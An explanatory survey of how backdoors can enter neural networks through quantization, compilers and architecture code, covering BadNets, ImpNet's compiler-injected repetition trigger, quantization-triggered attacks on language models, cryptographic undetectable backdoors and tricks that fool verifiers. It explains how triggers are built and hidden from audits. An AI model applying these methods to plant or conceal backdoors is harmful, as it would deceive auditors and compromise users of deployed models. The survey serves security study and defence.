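# Backdoors introduced by neural network compilers, quantization and architecture definitions

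## How a trained network becomes a running program

A neural network gets most of its behavior from numbers fitted to data, called weights or parameters, and only a small part from instructions that a programmer wrote. The weights make up most of the download when someone publishes a network, and people who want to know whether the network is safe usually check the weights. To run the network, somebody has to place the weights in a structure of operations, often round them so that they fit in memory, translate the result into code for a particular chip, and execute that code. Security researchers have built attacks on several of these steps. In these attacks, the published weights pass inspection, but the program that runs contains a backdoor, which is behavior that an attacker planted and that stays hidden until a chosen condition holds.

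### From code to chip

*Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) defines a small image classifier in about twenty lines of code using PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The classifier takes in a color image of 32 by 32 pixels and outputs ten scores, one for each class of object. The code lists the operations in order. First, a convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how well each patch matches. A function called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, and a pooling step keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block. The network repeats these three operations, then applies three fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. This code is the network's architecture, a term for the code or graph that specifies which operations a network performs and how they connect,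 but not the values of its weights.

This architecture has room for 62,006 weights, 48,120 of them in the first fully connected layer. Before training, the weights are random and the ten scores are meaningless. Training takes the architecture, the random weights and a set of labeled images, and adjusts the weights little by little until the scores mostly agree with the labels. It produces a new set of 62,006 weights and leaves the architecture unchanged.

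Inkawhich recommends saving only the weights. The file then contains ten named tables, including a 6 by 3 by 5 by 5 table for the filters of the first convolution. ReLU and pooling have no entries because they have no learned parameters, and the file contains no instructions for combining the tables. Whoever loads it must supply the architecture code separately. PyTorch can also save the "entire model", but even that file holds only a path to the code that defines the network. So someone could replace the pooling step with another that has the same output size, and the weights would load without an error.

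The small classifier takes up about 250 kilobytes at 32 bits per weight, so there is little reason to shrink it. According to *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model with seven billion weights needs about 26 gigabytes of memory at 32 bits per weight and about 3.3 gigabytes at 4 bits. Most home computers can't provide 26 gigabytes. Developers usually publish a model in full precision (16 or 32 bits per weight), and many users then quantize it by rounding the weights to a small set of values.

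*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives one description that fits three popular methods. The quantizer splits the weights into blocks and divides every weight in a block by the largest absolute value in it, so they all lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest permitted value and stores that value along with the divisor. For example, a block might hold the weights 0.40, −0.18, 0.06 and 0.22, and the permitted values might be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Dividing by 0.40 gives 1, −0.45, 0.15 and 0.55, which round to 1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The program multiplies these by 0.40 and computes with 0.40, −0.20, 0 and 0.20. Real blocks are longer and a 4-bit format allows up to sixteen values, but the procedure is the same. Rounding changes most weights slightly, and it turns many different blocks into the same block.

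Methods of this kind need so little computing that people run them at home on models they have just downloaded. Other methods use more computing to search for the rounding that does the least damage to the model. Egashira and colleagues note that with these methods, one party usually quantizes the model once and distributes the result. Who performs the rounding strongly affects who can attack it.

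The next step is compilation. PyTorch can run a network one operation at a time, straight from the architecture code, but this method, called eager execution, is slow, though convenient. A compiler, such as TVM or PyTorch's Inductor, turns the network into fast code for given hardware. It takes in the weights and a computation graph, which is the architecture written as a list of operations and connections. *TVM* (2018) describes graphs in which each node is an operation or an input to the program, and each edge shows that one operation uses another's result. Users seldom write such a graph by hand. In PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023), one function captures the graph from ordinary code and passes it to Inductor or to another compiler the user chooses, such as TVM. Graphs can also be shared as files. ONNX, which *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025)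 describes as an open standard independent of any hardware, lets a user train a network in one framework and run it in another.

Compilers rewrite the graph freely. They merge neighboring operations so that intermediate results never go to memory (operator fusion), compute in advance whatever does not depend on the input (constant folding), plan memory use, and rearrange data to suit the chip. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled a toy network of two operations with TVM. The original network multiplies its input x by 0.1 and adds 0.3, then subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1.0. The compiled version computes 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, though floating-point rounding can make the last digits differ. The compiler produced the 0.2, which appears nowhere in the original weights, so an auditor who compared the compiled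 program with the published file number by number would find a mismatch even if the compiler had not been tampered with.

The last step is execution. A runtime, which is a program that steps through the graph, may call a compiled function for each operation, or the compiler may have already turned the whole network into one block of machine code. In either case, the program takes an image and outputs ten scores. The scores can vary slightly. PyTorch's developers do not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, and a CPU and a GPU can give different results for the same input. The deployed artifact is the exact quantized or compiled model that runs in use, and it may differ from the published weights in its numbers, its operations and the order in which it performs them.

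### Backdoors that live in the weights

The best-known early backdoor used none of these later steps. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who cannot afford to train a network. The user sends an architecture to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if the network is accurate enough on images the user kept aside. Gu and colleagues remarked that a dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network to detect a secret signal and override the first network's output. But the user has fixed the architecture, so the trainer has to hide the backdoor entirely in the weights.

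Their simplest demonstration used a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger, meaning the condition that activates the backdoor, was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, labeled the copies with a wrong digit of their choice, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. They did this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The attack success rate is the share of inputs meeting the trigger condition for which the model does what the attacker wants, and it was 99.91% for the worst pair. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, a network for reading American road signs mistook a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed-limit sign.

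The user's accuracy test cannot catch this, because no image in it carries the trigger. But the backdoor is in the network's weights. When Gu and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of digit networks they had backdoored, they found some that responded specifically to the trigger. Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor because the user replaces every weight with random values and trains on clean data, which erases the filters that recognized the pixel. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They planted a BadNets backdoor in an image classifier, checked that it worked more than 90% of the time, replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network to recognize faces. Afterward the trigger affected the network no more than it affected one that had never had a backdoor.

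Retraining removes a backdoor from the weights only if the new training data are clean and the user replaces all the weights. Poisoned data would plant the backdoor again, and weights that are kept can preserve it. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutions of their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained only its fully connected layers, on Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had carried over.

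### What a weight audit examines

A weight audit is any check of a model's published weights at full precision before deployment. An auditor may look for weights with unusual values, search for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to one class, or run the model on many inputs and check its outputs. These checks could detect a BadNets backdoor because it is present in the published weights.

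*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) charts the whole pipeline, from data collection to the inputs of the running model, and marks 24 points where a defender could look and 24 where an attacker could insert a backdoor. A weight audit covers the trained weights and the model's behavior before conversion. It does not cover the quantized weights, the compiler's source code, the several forms the graph takes inside the compiler, the finished machine code, the runtime, the operating system or the chip. An auditor who tests the model runs its architecture code but may not read it, and a scanner that opens only the weights file does neither.

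None of this would matter if the later steps preserved the network's behavior, and Chen and colleagues observe that users generally assume compilers do. A careful user might also measure the accuracy of the deployed program. That would expose a broken compiler but not a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the test data would not contain the trigger. The accuracy test in BadNets missed the backdoor for the same reason.

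### Thompson's compiler

Concern about trusted tools is much older than this literature. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a C compiler that recognizes the source code of the Unix login program and compiles it to accept a password known to the attacker as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson added a second alteration. The C compiler is itself written in C, and the altered version also recognizes its own source and inserts both alterations into the compiler it builds. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes the alterations from the source. Every compiler that users then build from the clean source with the installed compiler contains both alterations. Reading the source will not reveal them, and recompiling does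 not help unless the user has a second, independent compiler for comparison. Thompson did implement the attack. The programmer Russ Cox told a Unix history mailing list that Thompson had mailed him the code, and according to lecture notes from NYU, Cox got it running on a simulator of the original machine. Garcia (2023), in *trusting trust code*, a message to the list soon after Cox's, admitted to having always wondered whether the attack was only a thought experiment.

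### Who attacks, and what they must control

A neural network's weights and architecture code roughly correspond to Thompson's source code, and the deployed artifact corresponds to his compiled program. Experimenters have since tried three kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker tampers with.

In the first case, the tool is malicious but the weights are clean. The victim may have trained the network personally on good data. Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the compiler, or at least the part that serves one type of hardware, and they describe three ways to gain that control. The attacker can offer an already compiled model for download. They can supply the compiler as a finished binary or an online service to people who will not check it against its source. Or they can contribute support for a new chip or a new optimization to an existing compiler and hide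 the extra code inside. Thompson's self-copying trick does not carry over directly, because a compiler such as TVM compiles networks, not itself. An attacker who works through its public source code therefore has to leave the change where a reviewer could read it. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the weights, and once the model is running, they only have to get it to process an input containing the trigger. Auditing the weights cannot reveal the backdoor, because the weights do not contain it.

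The second attacker leaves the official compiler or quantizer alone and publishes weights crafted so that the small changes the tool normally makes activate the malicious behavior. This attacker needs the means to train or fine-tune a model, a public site to host it, and a copy of the tool to study. Chen and colleagues mainly assume that the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use, but they also test what happens when the attacker guesses wrong. Egashira and colleagues point out that the attacker cannot control whether or how a user quantizes the model, and so does best to prepare for several popular methods at once. Two years later, Song and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no control over deployment after the upload.

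The trigger differs between the two tools. The attack by Chen and colleagues requires both compilation and a pattern in the input. In the attacks by Egashira and colleagues, quantization is itself the trigger, so an ordinary question from an ordinary user may then get the bad behavior. In both cases the auditor has the weights that cause the bad behavior, but the audit fails because the auditor tests them in a form that doesn't produce it.

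The third attacker writes the architecture, which the dishonest trainer in BadNets could not change. Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced a pooling step with one that also looks at the original image and disturbs the network's internal values when it finds the trigger. They consider three kinds of victim: one who uses the attacker's trained model as it is, one who fine-tunes it on new data, and one who keeps only the architecture and trains all the weights from scratch. In the third case, the attacker controls only a piece of model code that other people copy, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe such copying from open-source projects as extremely common. Retraining, which removes a BadNets backdoor, leaves this one in place because it is in the architecture rather than the weights.

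The line between architectural backdoors and malicious tools is blurry. Childress and colleagues count backdoors that a compiler inserts as architectural too, because both kinds add logic to the computation graph. This describes the result fairly, but the two kinds of attacker need different things, and so do the defenders. An architectural backdoor is already in the code that the victim downloads, where a reviewer could read it. An auditor who knew the trigger could also activate it at full precision, in eager execution, before compiling the model.

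## Theoretical results on why weights do not determine deployed behavior

A weight audit supports a conclusion about the deployed program only if the weights fix what that program does. Some notation helps to show what this would take. Let x be an input, A the architecture, w the weights, T the tools that quantize and compile the network, and h the hardware. The output of the deployed program is then

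y = F(x; A, w, T, h).

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this formula. It treats a trained model's output as a function of the input and the hardware, so one set of weights corresponds to a family of very similar functions. The longer formula adds the architecture and the tools in the same way. An auditor who tests the published weights evaluates F with no quantizer or compiler and on whatever hardware is available, while the user evaluates F at a different setting. The audit's results also hold for the user if F gives the same answers for every A, T and h that a user might choose. One counterexample for any of the three shows that they may not.

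The same weights file can load into architectures that compute different functions. If the file holds only the number 2, one architecture might multiply the input by it, and another might do the same but add 100 when the input is exactly 7. A dishonest compiler can also ignore the weights w and emit any program. The less obvious results concern honest tools and an unchanged architecture.

### Rounding

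Egashira and colleagues work out which weights become identical after quantization. Take a block whose largest absolute weight is s, and write the permitted values in increasing order as α₁, α₂, …, αₙ. A weight w rounds to αⱼ when w/s lies above the midpoint between αⱼ and its lower neighbor and below the midpoint between αⱼ and its upper neighbor. Multiplying by s gives the interval

s(αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 < w < s(αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2.

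Every weight in this interval becomes sαⱼ. The interval for the lowest permitted value runs from sα₁ to a midpoint, and the interval for the highest runs from a midpoint to sαₙ.

Suppose a block has two weights, 0.05 and 1.0, with a scale s of 1 and permitted values −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The midpoints on either side of 1/3 are 0 and 2/3, and 0.05 lies between them, so quantization rounds it to 1/3. Suppose also that 0.05 is the weight on the only input of a unit that fires when its total exceeds 0.2. On input 1, the total before quantization is 0.05 and the unit does not fire. After quantization, the total is about 0.33 and the unit fires. The unit's output changes even though the weight was correctly rounded to the nearest permitted value.

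Quantization would also change a weight of 0.6 to 1/3, but a unit with that weight already fires at full precision. So two blocks that behave differently before quantization can become identical after it.

The result for one weight also depends on the other weights in its block. If the second weight were 2.0 instead of 1.0, the scale would double and 0.05 would become about 0.67. Egashira and colleagues therefore keep the largest weight in each block fixed when they want to change the other weights without changing the quantized model.

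*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "quantization behavioral equivalence class" for the set of all full-precision models that a given quantizer turns into the same quantized model. It describes this set as a box with one dimension per weight, whose sides are the intervals above. This description is slightly too simple for quantizers that scale each block by its largest weight, because changing that weight changes the scale. If each block's largest weight stays fixed, the intervals for the remaining weights do form a box, and every model in it has the same quantized form.

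The central proposition is that two models with the same quantized weights can behave differently before quantization. Any practical quantizer maps at least some intervals of positive width to a single value each. Suppose a weight can move within such an interval and affects one of the network's output scores on a given input. The scores vary continuously with the weight, so if all other weights stay fixed, two values in the interval give different scores, yet both models quantize to the same weights. If the two highest scores were close, the predicted class can change as well.

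The two full-precision models behave differently but share the same quantized version, so at least one of them must behave differently from that version. An auditor who tests a full-precision model therefore cannot, in general, assume that the results hold after quantization.

The proposition is correct but weak. Its proof shows only that one score differs on one input, and the difference may be tiny. It doesn't show that the difference is harmful, and everyone who uses quantization already accepts small differences of this kind. The proposition is useful because it rules out a guarantee that someone might otherwise assume. Dardini and colleagues also note that the shape of the box depends on the format. In uniform 8-bit rounding, all the intervals for a given scale are equally wide. NF4, a popular 4-bit format, packs its sixteen values more densely near zero, so small weights can vary less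 than large ones within the box.

### What it means for a compiled model to be the same

A compiler is supposed to preserve what the network computes, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three things this could mean for a classifier. M(x) is the list of scores the original model gives the input x, and C(x) is the list from the compiled version.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x. All the scores agree exactly.
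- Decision equivalence: for every possible input, the highest score belongs to the same class in M(x) and C(x). The scores themselves may differ.
- Observable decision equivalence: the predicted classes agree on every input in some finite set, usually a random sample.

Each property implies the next, but the converse does not hold. A compiler that doubled every score would preserve all decisions but break semantic equivalence. A compiler that changed the answer for a single image would break decision equivalence, but a random sample would almost certainly not contain that image.

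Chen and colleagues tested three compilers (PyTorch's, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on three image classifiers, each on a CPU and a GPU, using 100 random test images. The scores differed in all eighteen combinations, with the largest deviations between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², but the predicted classes always matched. All three compilers therefore achieved observable decision equivalence on the sample, but none achieved semantic equivalence.

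Users need decision equivalence, but nobody can check it by trying every input. If a compiled model disagreed with the original on 3% of inputs, a random sample of 100 would miss every disagreement about one time in twenty. A larger sample would catch random errors, but not a backdoor that needs a secret trigger.

### Adding in a different order

The deviations come from the way computers store numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million), neighboring representable numbers are 8 apart. 10⁸ falls in this range and is a multiple of 8, so the computer stores it exactly. But −10⁸ + 1 is −99,999,999, which is not a multiple of 8, so the computer rounds it to −10⁸.

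Now add 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 in two ways:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic, but floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. A unit that outputs 1 when its total exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise will output 1 under the first grouping and 0 under the second. The next layer can multiply that value by any weight, so a rounding difference can change the network's final output.

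Networks seldom contain numbers as large as 10⁸, but they add up thousands of products at a time, and each addition can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 parts in 100 million. Compilers and the software for different chips regroup these additions to save time. Möller and colleagues give the example of a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01, so their squares sum to exactly 1. Changing only h, from an Nvidia A100 to an Nvidia H100, changed the computed sum from 0.99999994 to 0.99999905, because the two chips use different matrix multiplication routines that group the terms differently.

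If no score moves by more than δ, the predicted class can change only when the two highest scores are nearly tied, within 2δ of each other. For the largest deviations that Chen and colleagues measured, that gap is roughly two millionths or less, and few ordinary inputs produce scores that close. An attacker who can choose the weights can get around this by making the top two scores tie on a chosen input, or by placing a threshold early in the network so that later layers enlarge the difference. Researchers have tried both methods.

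### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In all these cases, the program that runs differs from the one the auditor tested. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an audit can fail even without such a difference. As in BadNets, the client relies on an outside trainer. The paper's example is a bank that wants a classifier for loan applications. An honest trainer runs a procedure called Train, while a dishonest one runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class, for example by changing the last digits of the requested loan amount.

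The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of Backdoor from the output of Train noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions: black-box undetectability, where the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, and white-box undetectability, where the auditor has the complete description of the network, including its weights and connections.

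Their black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert). Most of modern cryptography also requires one-way functions to exist.

In the proof, the attacker generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key and builds the matching verification key into the network. The altered network treats one part of its input as a message, one bit as the output the attacker wants, and another part as a signature on both. If the signature is valid, the network outputs that bit. Otherwise it outputs what the original network would. To activate the backdoor, the attacker writes the desired bit and a valid signature into the input, which changes at most n + 1 positions when signatures are n bits long. An auditor who found any input on which the two networks'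 outputs differ would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

This result severely limits what testing can find, but it does less to rule out detection by reading the code. Even an auditor with the full code cannot produce a triggering input, but the auditor may not need one, because a signature checker is an odd thing to find next to a loan classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues grant that someone who looks at the model may work out that it has a backdoor. A few rounds of further training usually won't remove the backdoor. The checker's output is constant on inputs without a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the construction, training should leave the checker's weights unchanged.

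The white-box theorem is much narrower and concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the method draws a random vector g and a random shift b and computes cos(2π(g·x + b)). It then trains only the weights that combine these cosines into a decision. The attacker follows this method on the client's own data and changes only how g is drawn. An honest trainer draws g from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The attacker first picks a secret vector k and then draws each g so that g·k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half.

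Adding k to the input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The theorem requires that ordinary inputs do not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. The vector k can be zero in most positions, so the altered input stays close to the original.

To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish the attacker's vectors from honestly sampled Gaussian ones. Goldwasser and colleagues built on earlier work in cryptography to show that anyone who could do so efficiently could also solve two well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, and the other is to find a full set of short independent vectors. The theorem assumes that at least one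 of these problems is infeasible even for a quantum computer.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices. As the lattices grow, it takes far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought possible. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that reviewed the work, the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure, and Anthropic found no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices. The white-box theorem relies on the hardness of lattice problems in general, so the new algorithm does not affect it.

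Goldwasser and colleagues present the white-box construction as a proof of concept. Anyone who obtains both the original and backdoored versions of an input can subtract one from the other to recover k. Most networks in use start from random weights and then train all of them, and nobody has shown that this backdoor would survive such training. Unlike in the results on rounding and compilation, the weights here do determine what the network does, but an auditor has no feasible way to learn the relevant part of that behavior from them.

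Ordinary data poisoning, as in BadNets, cannot reach this level of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get an equally good recognizer. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for this defender to learn.

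Kaneko tested two triggers, each dependent on a secret key, on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the key was simple, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's result offers limited reassurance because the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger, which a real auditor usually lacks. Reconstructing a known backdoor is also a different task from discovering that one exists. The argument further requires that the architecture and the random numbers used in training do not depend on the trigger. It therefore does not cover the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, which tampers with those random numbers, or attacks that write the trigger into the architecture.

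### Proofs about a slightly different program

No sample of inputs can establish decision equivalence, but programs called verifiers try to prove properties of a network instead of sampling its behavior. A typical verifier takes a network and an image and tries to prove that no image within a small distance of it gets a different label. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, including any trigger within that distance. However, many verifiers treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

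Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this mismatch to find counterexamples. Using an ordinary trained network, they looked for images that a verifier only just certified as safe. They then searched the surrounding region that the proof covered and found images that the running network misclassified. They also designed networks for which a second, less exact kind of verifier reached wrong conclusions.

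In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier, which in exact arithmetic always either proves a property or finds a counterexample. They built a small network in which rounding errors made the verifier's answer differ greatly from the correct one, and showed that an attacker could use it to add a backdoor to any other network. The verifier missed the backdoor entirely. The added part is easy to spot by eye in its plain form, but they also found ways to disguise it.

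*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) argues that a verifier can account for its own rounding and still produce bounds that the deployed program violates. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounding outward, so that the exact answer is certain to lie between the bounds. In the earlier example, a verifier that computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 with intervals gets 1 for both bounds, which is correct because the exact answer is 1. But a deployed program that groups the terms the other way outputs 0, so the bounds hold for the formula but not for the program.

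Szász and colleagues call the first property theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. They built networks that behave differently in different environments by responding to the order and precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A practically sound verifier would have to account for every order of operations that the deployed program might use, and they argue that this is much harder to compute. The order can vary between runs even on the same machine. In terms of F, a proof has to cover T and h as well as A and w.

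### How much has to change

Results of the opposite kind also exist. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, ask how large a change in the weights must be before a prediction can flip. Let γ be the margin on some input, meaning the score of the correct class minus the next highest score. Let L be a number such that moving the weights by a distance D never moves the list of scores by more than L × D. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it can fall by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move. A flip therefore requires

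γ ≤ √2 × L × D.

If quantization or another form of compression moves the weights by less than γ/(√2 L), it cannot change the prediction on that input, even if an attacker chose the weights.

The same reasoning applies to the unit with weight 0.05 and threshold 0.2. It needed its total to rise by 0.15 to fire, and rounding to four permitted values raised it by 0.28. With sixteen evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, rounding could have moved the weight by at most 0.07, and the unit would not have fired whether the weight was rounded up or down.

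For real networks, the bound is conservative. Evans and Tanner tested it on an image classifier with a backdoor that activates when the network is pruned, meaning that a share of its weights is set to zero. On the one image they examined, the margin was 2.55. With 10% of the weights pruned, the right-hand side of the inequality was 1.61, so the prediction could not change. At 11% it was 5.40, which exceeded the margin, so the bound no longer guaranteed the same prediction. The prediction did not change until 17%, when the right-hand side was almost 73.

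They also estimated L from the slope of the scores at a single setting of the weights, but a strict guarantee would need a value that holds all the way from the old weights to the new ones. The inequality covers one input at a time, while a user would want it to cover every input, including triggers nobody has thought of. It also does not apply to a changed architecture or a different order of additions, because the output can then change even though D is zero.

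There is a wide gap between these bounds and the existence proofs. The proposition on equivalence classes guarantees that some model differs from its quantized version, but doesn't estimate how many models differ noticeably. Non-associativity guarantees that compiled scores can deviate, but the deviations changed no predictions in the eighteen combinations that Chen and colleagues measured. In a model that nobody has tampered with, nothing pushes the errors toward a particular harmful answer. An attacker has to arrange that while keeping the model good enough that people want to download it, and none of the theorems about rounding or compilation implies that this is feasible. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that staying inside their intervals guarantees that the quantized model remains malicious, but doesn't guarantee that the intervals are wide enough to contain a full-precision model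 that behaves well.

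## Experiments with a tampered compiler or quantizer

A compiler reads the whole network and writes the program that runs, so an attacker who controls the compiler can backdoor a clean network by adding operations, without relying on rounding errors. Clifford and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind, ImpNet, into their own copy of TVM.

### Where ImpNet enters the graph

TVM translates a network in stages. It first takes the computation graph, in which a single node can stand for a whole convolution, and makes network-wide changes such as constant folding. In the version that Clifford and colleagues used, this form of the network was called Relay. Apache TVM's current documentation, *Design and Architecture*, describes a form called Relax that plays the same role. Second, TVM turns each operation into a small program that spells out its loops, memory use and parallel threads. Third, a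 backend, the part of the compiler that serves one type of hardware, translates these programs into a language such as CUDA for Nvidia chips. Other tools then produce the machine code.

ImpNet enters at the end of the first stage, just before TVM breaks the graph up into separate programs. At that point the model's input and its final output are still in the same graph, so a few new nodes can connect them directly. The infected compiler adds a detector, which reads the input and produces d = 1 if the trigger is present and d = 0 if not. It also adds a conditional output, built by multiplication. In effect, the model now computes

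output = d × (attacker's output) + (1 − d) × (original output).

When d is 0, the original output passes through unchanged. TVM then compiles the new nodes along with all the others.

Clifford and colleagues used TVM to compile the whole model ahead of time into machine code, because a defender would find it much harder to reconstruct the graph from machine code than from a file that a runtime interprets. The added operations had a negligible effect on running time. Cleaning up the model beforehand would not help the user because, as Childress and colleagues point out, a tainted build process can put the malicious logic back each time it exports the model.

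### A trigger made of repetitions

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a mask, which is a list of M zeros and ones. Write s(i) for the i-th entry of the mask and x(j) for the j-th word of the input. The trigger is present if there are a word A and a starting offset Δ such that, for every i from 1 to M,

x(Δ + i) = A when s(i) = 1, and x(Δ + i) ≠ A when s(i) = 0.

For example, the mask 1 0 0 1 0 1 matches the text "Cats and small dogs and birds and fish" when A = "and" and Δ = 1. The comparison starts at the second word, and the six words from there are "and", "small", "dogs", "and", "birds", "and", so the backdoor activates. Moving "small" gives "Cats and dogs and small birds and fish", where the pattern from the second word is 1 0 1 0 0 1. This does not match the mask, and no other choice of A or Δ works. The two texts contain the same words, and neither looks odd.

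The attacker doesn't have to fix A in advance. "Cats or small dogs or birds or fish" would activate the same backdoor. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated the attack on BERT, an early language model, which they used as a filter for harmful text. The filter flagged a threat to blow up buses and train stations, but passed a similar threat in which the spacing of seven "and"s matched the mask.

Repetition is a convenient signal for a compiler to look for. Text usually goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into numbered units, before it reaches the compiled model. The compiler's code may never receive the original letters, but a repeated word still appears as a repeated number. Clifford and colleagues also made a version that doesn't require the attacker to compose text with "and" in the right places. They inserted blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces, into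 an existing text. The tokenizer replaced each word that contained one with the same "unknown word" unit, and the spacing of those units matched the mask. This works on any text, but a defender who looks for strange characters can spot it more easily.

For images, the mask is a 10-by-10-pixel block with separate layers for red, green and blue. The attacker picks a patch with little contrast, takes its average color, and shifts individual values by a single step according to the mask. In one example, an invisible change to a patch on a cat's front foot made the infected classifier label the cat a lion.

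### Why testing does not find the trigger

Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses someone who knows the scheme would have to get right. The image mask has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 entries, which gives it 300 bits of entropy, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible masks. A defender with only black-box access can't start from a rough guess and improve it, because a pattern with 299 correct entries looks the same as one with none. Even if every test image ruled out a trillion masks, the search would take about 2 × 10⁷⁸ images.

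The text trigger is far weaker. Clifford and colleagues count K^Q possible patterns for a trigger with Q "and"s, where neighboring "and"s can be up to K words apart. With K = 9 and Q = 7, as in their example, that gives about 4.8 million patterns, or just over 22 bits. (Seven "and"s have only six gaps between them, so counting only the gaps would give about 19 bits.) They searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match, so ordinary test data would almost certainly not contain it. But they claim only that 22 bits would fend off a casual defender. Someone who knew K and Q and could test a thousand texts a second would get through all 4.8 million patterns in about 80 minutes. The attacker could prevent this by using a longer pattern, but that would require a longer text.

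ImpNet's trigger is also less well protected than that of the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, where even an auditor with the full code cannot produce a working trigger. ImpNet's detector has to contain the mask, so anyone who finds the detector in the compiled program can read the mask and use it. Anyone who recognizes the pattern in a triggered input can also use it.

In the tests, ImpNet had a 100% attack success rate and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, for both images and text. These results follow almost directly from the design. The detector checks for an exact match rather than a learned pattern, so it never misses an intact trigger, and clean inputs never contain one by accident. Exact matching also makes this version fragile, and Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that JPEG compression or added noise could destroy the image trigger.

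### How an infected compiler could reach a victim

Of the three routes that Clifford and colleagues describe, the easiest for an attacker is to offer a precompiled model for download. People routinely accept compiled models, since nearly every app that contains a model ships it at least partly compiled. Clifford and colleagues concede that somebody who distributes a precompiled model could just as easily use another kind of backdoor, but they argue that ImpNet is harder to detect, survives retraining and does no harm on clean inputs. Surviving retraining matters little on this route because, as Chen, Peng and colleagues note, compiled models usually lack the functions needed for training.

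ImpNet has a clearer advantage when the victim trains and audits the model before compiling it, but the attacker then has to supply the compiler. Clifford and colleagues expect that this would work on most users, because modern compilers are very complex and hard to audit if they are proprietary. It would also let one attacker reach many models. Becoming the supplier is the hard part, because the attacker would have to run a compiler company, work for one or break into one. An attacker who doesn't know which models will be compiled also has to choose what output to force without knowing what it means. The demonstrations used known models, so they leave this problem open.

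The remaining route is to hide the backdoor in a contribution to an existing compiler. This is more likely to succeed if the compiler's maintainers mainly check that the new code works instead of reading every line. Attackers have put malicious code into machine-learning software before, including a dependency of PyTorch in December 2022. But Clifford and colleagues tampered with their own copy of TVM, so their experiment does not test whether reviewers would have accepted the change.

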